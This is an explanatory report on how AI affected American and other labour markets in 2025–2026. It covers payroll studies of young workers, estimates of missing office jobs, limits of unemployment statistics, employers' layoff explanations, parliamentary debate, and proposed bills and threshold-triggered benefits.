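The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The finding is more persuasive because former Biden administration officials founded the lab and had no reason to help the Trump White House. The researchers themselves raised the main objection, writing that their method would detect a house burning down but might miss "a small fire starting on the stove".

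Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, also found no sign of an overall effect in data on jobs created and lost at American workplaces up to early 2026. Industries more exposed to AI did no worse than others. They note that this could mean AI has had no effect on payrolls or that firms are adopting it gradually. In their model, a sudden jump in efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of 1% and then recover.

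Their paper also gives officials a better argument than most they have used. Statisticians record job losses at existing firms promptly, but a new kind of work may not appear in payrolls until somebody has started a company, found customers and hired staff. By 1998, firms started in 1978 or later employed 42% of American workers. Anyone who counted only the jobs existing firms were losing in the early 1980s would have been far too pessimistic about computers. However, a worker who loses a job in 2026 cannot wait 20 years for new firms to grow.

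### Young workers

The clearest evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

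Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Workers over 30 had no comparable gap, and employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4% across all ages.

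The gap came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations were not leaving or losing their jobs more often than before. In 2026 the people already in the job were doing fairly well and newcomers were missing out, the opposite of what happened when AT&T replaced telephone operators with dial exchanges. In that case the women already in the job suffered most, and later school-leavers found other work.

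Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed whole tasks to the AI, but not in those where they mostly worked alongside it. One possible reason is that AI is better at reproducing what people learn from textbooks than what they learn from years of practice, and new graduates have mainly textbook knowledge.

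The table shows, in percentage points, how much more slowly employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The figures allow for other differences between the occupations.

| Allowing for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
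| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap. Adjusting for education makes a large difference, and the adjusted estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything else that reduced hiring of young graduates would look like an effect of AI. But AI may itself be the reason firms want fewer graduates, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. The gap also appears in occupations that do not require a degree, which makes AI a more likely cause.

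There are other reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, although they were back to roughly their earlier positions by late 2022. ADP's customers include too many large firms to represent the whole economy, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The three economists write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the August 2026 results, that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. But SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the United States and Britain.

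*Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper published in September 2026, found something similar by looking at what people had studied. Among new graduates from the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they went into lower-paying sectors.

The same month, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, reported no such deterioration. Their data came from the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. Recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, and had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the graduates' rate by nearly two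 percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

The two results can both be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café earns less than expected but is not unemployed. If a fifth of graduates studied the most exposed subjects, a fall of 5 percentage points in their employment rate lowers the rate for all graduates by only 1 point. The household survey also reaches few recent graduates each month, so it can miss a moderate change.

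### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published a larger estimate, reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). If white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would have been about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There were about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place".

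The estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend in white-collar employment. If annual growth would have been 0.2 percentage points lower after 2019 than before, even without AI, the estimate of missing jobs falls by about 470,000. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

Two of their other figures do not depend on the trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its recent average, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Neither figure proves that AI is responsible, but both make a general lack of demand a less convincing explanation, because it should have hurt other kinds of work too.

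### How large an effect would have to be

The national data show no sign of job losses from AI, but how reassuring that is depends on how large the losses would have to be to show up. Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is an average of about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so by this count AI accounts for about one layoff in 340.

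The household survey cannot detect anything so small. It covers about 60,000 households, and statisticians generally cannot distinguish a monthly change in the unemployment rate from sampling noise unless it is at least about 0.2 percentage points. In a labour force of around 170 million, that is about 340,000 people. An extra 5,000 unemployed people would raise the rate by 0.003 points. Even if all 208,000 had stayed unemployed since losing their jobs, the rate would be only about 0.12 points higher.

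In reality most of them will have found other work. If each displaced person takes three months to do so, a steady 5,000 layoffs a month keeps about 15,000 people unemployed at any one time. To keep 340,000 people unemployed, AI would have to displace about 113,000 a month, or nearly 1.4 million a year. Even that many displacements could be hidden if unemployment fell for some other reason.

The national unemployment rate is therefore good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it is nearly useless for telling whether AI displaces 50,000 people a year or 500,000. On the highest estimate, Chinese imports eliminated about 200,000 American jobs a year between 1999 and 2011, and that loss also barely showed in national figures.

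### Hires that never happen

The calculation above counts only layoffs, but most of the evidence from 2026 concerns people firms did not hire. Walter Buckingham told Congress in 1955 that automation would displace people this way, and such displacement is still hard to measure.

Suppose employers in a city use AI instead of hiring the 1,000 graduates they would normally take on as junior programmers and analysts. Perhaps 600 of the graduates take jobs that pay less, and the labour force survey counts them as employed. Another 200 stay at university or stop looking for work, so the survey leaves them out of the labour force. The remaining 200 look for work and are counted as unemployed. The city has lost 1,000 good starting jobs, but unemployment has risen by only 200, and nothing in the survey links those 200 to AI.

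In the payroll data, the decline in occupations exposed to AI would by itself have reduced total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds by about 6%. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of that, so the total fell by only 2%. Officials can take some comfort from this, because it suggests that many young people found other work. But someone who spends three years working in a shop instead of as a junior analyst does not learn to be a senior analyst, so firms may run short of experienced people in the 2030s.

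Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that about ten people with current AI systems could do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did when he ran it. He thinks AI could do 95% of his own first job there, as a junior economist in the 1990s. Most of the council's staff are professors on leave or young economists who soon move on, so the council could shrink to ten people within a few years without dismissing anyone.

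Other economists disagree with him. According to EconoTimes, Casey Mulligan, who also worked at the council, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices had increased the demand for economists. This is a small-scale example of Jevons' paradox. It is still unclear whether the same holds for junior staff in most offices.

### Why employers' explanations mislead

When statistics cannot identify AI as the cause of a job loss, employers' explanations are another source of evidence, but they can overstate or understate AI's role. Goldman's count relies on such explanations, since it uses what companies announced.

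A firm that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient rather than admit its mistake. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI. In early 2024 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, told staff that further job cuts would help to fund its AI ambitions, as TechRadar notes. Those workers lost their jobs because of AI in a sense, but AI had not taken over their work. Layoff counts can also combine AI with other causes. In July 2025 the employment consultants Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked nearly half of the month's announced layoffs to AI and "technological updates", according to Lichtenberg, and the second category could include almost any new software.

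Other companies have reason not to announce that software has replaced people, since doing so may anger staff and customers. A firm that leaves posts vacant has no layoffs to announce. Some employers may not know that AI was the cause. If a manufacturer starts translating its manuals with AI, the translation agency it used to pay may lay people off and give the loss of a client as the reason. Goldman's figure of 208,000 could therefore be too high as a count of the layoffs it covers and far too low as an estimate of AI's total effect.

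### Incentives and evidence

The White House had several reasons to prefer a reassuring answer about AI and jobs. The Council of Economic Advisers calculated that AI-related investment had raised output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and compared this to the railway boom of the nineteenth century. If companies stopped building data centres, the economy would slow. The council also presented AI as a race with China and other countries, and deregulation as part of the plan for winning it. An administration that has taken credit with voters for a strong economy will also not want to announce that an industry it favours is keeping graduates from getting their first jobs.

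These incentives may have affected what officials chose to measure. The council's economists wrote that AI's effects on output and jobs were uncertain and needed constant monitoring. But they proposed tracking productivity, investment, the performance of AI models and how widely people used them. None of these would show whether a displaced worker or a new graduate had found a job.

Officials can have a motive to discount job losses and still be right. The Yale researchers had no such motive, and they reached the same conclusion about the workforce as a whole. The executives who warn of mass unemployment have interests of their own, since software that can replace half of a company's junior staff would be worth a great deal. On the evidence available in December 2026, AI has not caused a visible rise in national unemployment.

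Hassett's "no sign in the data" went further than that. Four months earlier, the council had cited the first version of the payroll study as showing that employment was falling among young workers in exposed occupations. He could have said instead that there was no proof. His words were defensible if taken literally, because nobody loses a job when an employer declines to hire, but the evidence of harm was in hiring.

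Furman warned in his November essay that "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" could stop people from facing the problem honestly. He was replying mainly to economists, many of them friends and former colleagues, who had criticised his remarks about replacing the council's staff. He described the dangers as risks, not certainties. His warning applies best to officials who use the national unemployment rate to dismiss concerns about young office workers.

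Hassett's December test has the same weakness. Total payrolls could fall for three more months because of lower immigration rather than AI, or they could recover while graduates' prospects kept getting worse. He was, however, talking about the strength of the economy, not about AI. The government already holds records it can use to track particular age groups and industries, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these show broadly the same pattern as their own data. Hassett's task force could use them to specify how far the hiring of young people would have to fall, and for how long, to persuade the White House that AI was doing harm.

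## AI and jobs, 2025–2026: what has drawn attention and what has been enacted

Politicians in many countries began to discuss AI's effects on work after 2023, but still rarely. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments. Even in 2026, fewer than one speech in a hundred concerned AI and work. Members who raised the subject usually wanted their country to adopt AI faster, and hardly ever proposed paying people who lost work because of it.

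### What members of parliament say

The speeches run from January 2023 to April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg searched them for words connected with AI and automation in each language, which produced 19,411 candidates. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to classify each candidate in its original language by whether it was about work, whether the speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted done. They did not give the model the speaker's party. This process identified 5,317 speeches about AI and work.

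To check the model, a researcher coded 538 speeches by hand. The researcher agreed with 97% of the model's decisions that a speech was about AI and work, and the model found 96% of the speeches the researcher had labelled that way. On 190 deliberately difficult cases, the model's labels for relevance matched a second coder's 86% of the time. The labels are therefore reliable enough for broad comparisons. The study leaves out speeches that the word search missed, such as one about a call centre closing in which the speaker didn't mention AI.

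Speeches mentioning AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of them that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches that mentioned AI and dealt with work therefore tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2% to about 0.6%.

| Response | Share of responses proposed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement | 55.2% | Help for firms, infrastructure, national AI strategies |
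| Regulation or restriction | 21.8% | Workers' rights over automated decisions, bans, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, lessons in using AI |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment benefits, basic income, shorter hours |

In more than three years, members of these parliaments proposed compensation only about 125 times. Many of their proposals for regulation dealt with issues other than job losses. The largest group, 36% of the regulation proposals, covered copyright and protection for the media and creative work. Safeguards against displacement made up 27% of the regulation proposals and about 6% of all the responses proposed.

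The compensation figure shows how often politicians connect AI with compensation, not how much they support the welfare state. It would leave out a member who called for better unemployment benefits without mentioning AI, even though those benefits would help people displaced by AI.

Parties differed mainly in whether they saw AI as good or bad for workers. About 90% of radical-left speeches with a clear view presented AI as a threat. Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties presented it as an opportunity in more than 80% of theirs. So did the radical right, although earlier research found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, but proposed enablement more than anything else.

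Governing parties were more optimistic than opposition parties and more likely to favour enablement, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year. This fits the idea that responsibility for growth makes ministers discount warnings. But the study can't show that holding office causes the optimism, because parties that are already optimistic may be more likely to win elections or join coalitions. Following the same parties before and after they entered government would be a better test.

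### Warnings, layoffs and an election

Several events in 2025 and 2026 might have pushed AI and jobs onto the agenda. The first was Dario Amodei's warning in May 2025 about entry-level white-collar jobs. It does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it was a forecast and the harm had not yet happened. White House advisers dismissed such predictions that summer.

Members of Congress took them more seriously. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released a report in which the minority staff of the Senate labour committee warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff had used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could do, so the result, like Frey and Osborne's 47%, was not really a forecast. In November Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to make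 companies report job losses from AI. In its headline, Fox News described senators as warning of 20% unemployment, the top of Amodei's range.

In February 2026, Citrini Research's scenario of mass obsolescence alarmed investors, and the White House responded by disputing its economics. The same month, the payments company Block announced that it would cut nearly half of its staff, about 4,000 people, saying that AI let smaller teams do the work. Block's announcement came closer to a focusing event than most displacement does, because it had a specific date, company and number of job losses. But it did not devastate a particular town, and investors welcomed it.

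The most visible response in Congress came in March, with a new bipartisan bill for an Economy of the Future Commission and a request that federal agencies collect more data on AI and work, both listed in an April statement by Senator Mark Warner (2026). The events of February may have helped, but Warner had been introducing bills on AI and work since November. According to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, members introduced six bills explicitly about the subject in the year to mid-March 2026.

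Employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to the employment consultants Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that this was 21% of all the cuts the firm tracked. However, the firm tracks only announced cuts, and the AI cuts were less than 1% of all American layoffs. AI will therefore look like a much larger cause of layoffs to people who follow the news than to officials who use the national figures.

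Only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, according to a February survey cited in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026). Nearly two-thirds, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate it. These answers are weak evidence that people want help with job losses, since someone worried about faked videos would answer the same way. Garekar attributes Washington's hesitation partly to how scattered the losses are. Technology companies are also large political donors, and unions represent only a small part of the white-collar workforce.

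Opposition to AI has been easiest to organise around data centres because they are physical sites where people can protest, whereas graduates who never get an interview have no such site. Garekar found signs opposing data centres in the suburbs of Philadelphia, where residents complained about noise, water and electricity bills. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on new data centres.

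The midterm elections on 3 November gave politicians a reason to have a plan. Two of the most ambitious bills came shortly before the elections, in late September and on 23 October, and neither had much chance of passing in the time left. Brookings points out that campaign platforms often offer only broad proposals, and it is too early to know whether the new Congress will do more when it meets in January 2027.

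### When the warning comes from the manufacturer

In earlier cases, the companies that made or used the machines usually denied that the machines would cause lasting harm, as Henry Ford did in the Depression and the chairman of U.S. Steel did in 1955. Amodei, by contrast, was warning about his own product. His warning is harder to dismiss as ignorance because Anthropic knows what its unreleased models can do. But it is weaker evidence about employment than about the models' abilities, because employment also depends on how quickly firms buy the software and what they do with the savings. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in being believed.

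The warnings gave politicians a source to cite in support of their own proposals. In a May 2026 article in The American Prospect, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar used Amodei's forecast to argue for a mass employment programme that AI would pay for. The warnings also gave politicians specific companies to tax, since a handful of well-known firms make the leading AI models. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres, and Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock to set up a public wealth fund. Voters who would not blame a machine may blame the company that made it, but experiments conducted before 2023, which dealt with robots, cannot show whether they will.

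AI companies are also helping to choose the remedies. Anthropic has published a plan for displaced workers, and the chip maker NVIDIA co-sponsored a task force on the subject. Both would probably prefer the government to compensate workers rather than restrict AI. That is a reason to check what their plans leave out, but not to reject them, since some of the proposed measures would cost the industry money.

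### What governments have done

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main bills on AI and jobs. Most of the measures that had taken effect were ways to count job losses.

| Measure | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Warner–Hawley bill, November 2025 | Quarterly reports from large employers on jobs affected by AI | In committee |
| Economy of the Future Commission bill, March 2026 | A commission on helping workers adapt | Introduced |
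| Kelly bill, September 2026 | A fund for workers, paid for by AI companies | Introduced |
| Wyden bill, October 2026 | Longer unemployment benefits that cover more people | Introduced |
| New York's layoff notices, 2025 | Employers tick a box if AI or automation caused a layoff | In use |
| New York AI Labor Information Act, 2026 | Private employers report how AI affects their workforce | Passed by the legislature; sponsors were still asking the governor to sign it in late August |
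| California's tracker, July 2026 | Monthly figures on benefit claims from exposed occupations | In use |
| Britain's AI and the Future of Work Unit, January 2026 | Monitors AI's effects and advises ministers | Set up |

The Warner–Hawley bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would require large companies and federal agencies to report how many people they had laid off or hired because of AI, and how many posts they had left empty because software now did the work. The Labor Department would publish the totals, which would fill a gap in the data that officials have complained about since the 1950s. Federal agencies made a similar count in 1964, but only of their own staff. Policy Soup's page tracking the bill still listed it in committee ten months after its introduction.

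The bill's main weakness is that employers would decide whether AI was the cause. New York has already tried such self-reporting on a small scale. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told the state labor department to add a question about AI to the notices that employers must file before large layoffs, as OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now* describes. According to press reports a year later, no company had yet ticked the box for AI. Giella counts three states with disclosure rules of this kind. Layoff notices also don't cover people a company decides not to hire, so the Warner–Hawley bill's question about unfilled jobs matters.

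California uses unemployment claims, rather than employers' explanations, to look for job losses linked to AI. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) combines those claims with estimates of how much of each occupation's work AI can do. The researchers describe these estimates as only an indirect proxy for the actual use of AI. If claims from translators and programmers rise faster than claims from plumbers, the state has an early sign of trouble, but not proof that AI is the cause. New graduates who have never held a job usually can't claim benefits, so the tracker misses the group for which the evidence of harm is clearest.

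The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for a research hub in the Labor Department to study AI's effects on workers and plan for several scenarios. A year later, Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) described two senators, one from each party, still pressing for better figures. In Britain, the government that set up the new unit also promised AI training for 10 million workers by 2030. The programme was large by international standards, but it was meant to spread the use of AI and offered little to people who had already lost their jobs.

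Republicans and Democrats have worked together on bills to gather information or set up a commission, but the bills that would spend heavily on workers came from Democrats. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax large technology companies to pay for training, paid work experience and a stronger safety net. Its supporters include the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) lists only Democrats as co-sponsors of Senator Ron Wyden's bill.

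Wyden's bill fits Kingdon's idea of a solution waiting for a problem. Wyden helped lead a failed attempt to expand unemployment insurance after the pandemic, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence*, and AI gave him a new argument for reform. All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

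Some unions have won more from employers than from Congress. Garekar reports that the Communications Workers of America obtained contract terms on AI tools and workplace surveillance. In May 2026 journalists at the news site Politico used arbitration to force its owner to shut down two AI tools that had published error-filled reports without an editor's review. Like the dockworkers' contract of 2018, these agreements protect people already employed in unionized jobs.

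### Commissions and private money

Private groups have moved faster than Congress. RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo launched in 2026, has a $500 million fund to help workers change jobs. Its first partners included Bank of America and Anthropic, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. Raimondo wants to change how the country trains workers and moves them between jobs, and she opposes both slowing AI down and a universal basic income. The fund is large for a charity, but if retraining cost $10,000 a person, it would cover 50,000 workers, or about one in 34 of the people American employers lay off in a month.

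Raimondo also chairs a commission with Paul Ryan, the Republican former speaker of the House. The Urban Institute and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, host it jointly. The Urban Institute's *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* describes a year's work to prepare "practical policy playbooks" for several possible futures. The commission also aims to influence the candidates' platforms for the 2028 presidential election. Congress adopted few of the main recommendations of the automation commission that reported in 1966, even though it had created that commission, and it has no obligation to respond to a private one.

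The third group has already reported. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, announced a task force with NVIDIA in October 2025. The task force wrote in its interim report, *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (May 2026), that the country did not have "the luxury of waiting for certainty". SCSP published the final report, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, that December. The task force found that AI had not caused mass unemployment and that the reasons for weak entry-level hiring were still disputed, but it thought it prudent to prepare for difficult scenarios.

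They made 19 recommendations and wanted work on them to begin within 12 to 24 months. One is a partnership, run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, to combine government and company data. Nine concern education or access to AI, including subsidised AI accounts for students and small businesses, which would also benefit companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on. The rest include paid first jobs for new workers, changes to unemployment insurance, help with moving and special assistance for people displaced by AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) notes that the proposed AI Prosperity Fund has no stated size or source of money, and that the government has enacted none of the recommendations.

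### Deciding in advance how much evidence is enough

Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, argues that governments can act without knowing the scale or pace of displacement. An official reluctant to spend on job losses that may never happen could still agree now on what would change their mind. The SCSP task force recommends setting labour-market thresholds in advance that would start programmes automatically. Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, would use an index of job disruption to trigger a tax on corporate equity, so that the revenue would come when it was needed.

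Anthropic (2026) published a detailed version in June, based mainly on the national unemployment rate.

| Unemployment rate | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all adults, wage insurance, training tied to particular employers, tax credits for firms that retrain their staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits in every state, payments to people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job, and possibly rules on how fast firms may displace workers |
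| Above past records | Lasting income support, perhaps with new taxes on capital, consumption or the use of AI |

Anthropic wants the first group of measures adopted now, whatever happens to employment. Wage insurance, for example, might pay a translator who had earned $70,000 and found new work at $50,000 half of the difference, or $10,000 a year, for a limited time. Anthropic cites American evidence that such payments got people back to work and covered their own cost, but acknowledges that trials in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. It also warns that tax credits for keeping staff can prop up unproductive firms.

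Suppose that when unemployment reaches the 10% trigger, 4 million people use up the usual 26 weeks of benefit and each draw another 20 weeks at $450 a week. The extension costs $36 billion. If there is a 10% chance that unemployment will rise that far, the expected cost is $3.6 billion, and the government pays nothing if it never does. With an automatic trigger, nobody has to prove that AI caused a particular layoff, and Congress does not have to negotiate an emergency law during a crisis. It has repeatedly had to negotiate such laws despite an existing programme of extended benefits, whose triggers can respond late and unevenly.

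A recession could set off the payments even if AI had nothing to do with it. That would be a small error, because people who lose work in a recession need the money too. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, make the broader objection that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. Anthropic cites research finding that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work during the 2008 recession and the pandemic. That is reassuring about an extra 20 weeks of benefits when jobs are scarce, but less so about benefits that last for years.

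The larger problem is the high threshold. With unemployment at 4% and a labour force of about 170 million, around 10 million more people would have to be out of work before the rate reached 10%. Chinese competition eliminated at most 2.4 million American jobs over 12 years, so it would not have triggered the payments by itself. Wyden's bill would extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%. Since the Second World War the national rate has been that high only in the mid-1970s, the early 1980s, the years after the 2008 financial crisis and 2020. Thresholds this high protect people in a national catastrophe, but not when job losses are confined to one trade or town.

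Using benefit claims as the trigger would not solve this. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 did not rise when unemployment did. Any official statistic can also come under political pressure once billions of dollars depend on it. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a weak jobs report. Congress can also repeal a trigger. In 1981 it cut Trade Adjustment Assistance after claims surged.

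Some economists would insure workers specifically against losing their jobs to AI. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would give displaced workers longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance, with an income guarantee to follow if joblessness became widespread and permanent. At Brookings, Litan (2026) works out the cost of another scheme in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Any scheme limited to AI would require proof that AI caused a job loss, and a similar requirement crippled the early trade programme. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends improving ordinary unemployment insurance instead.

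Ordinary insurance would still miss people who have never had a job. A narrower trigger could help them without testing what caused their trouble. The government might agree to pay $25,000 towards the first-year wages of each of 200,000 young trainees, at a total cost of $5 billion. Payments would start whenever employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 10% behind employment of the same age group in other occupations. In the payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, the gap was already about 15% in mid-2025, so the payments would have started by then.

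Employers would claim some of this money for people they were going to hire anyway. If they would have hired half the trainees without it, each additional job would cost $50,000 rather than $25,000. The gap might also have opened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker demand for graduates generally, but the trainees would still have needed a first job.
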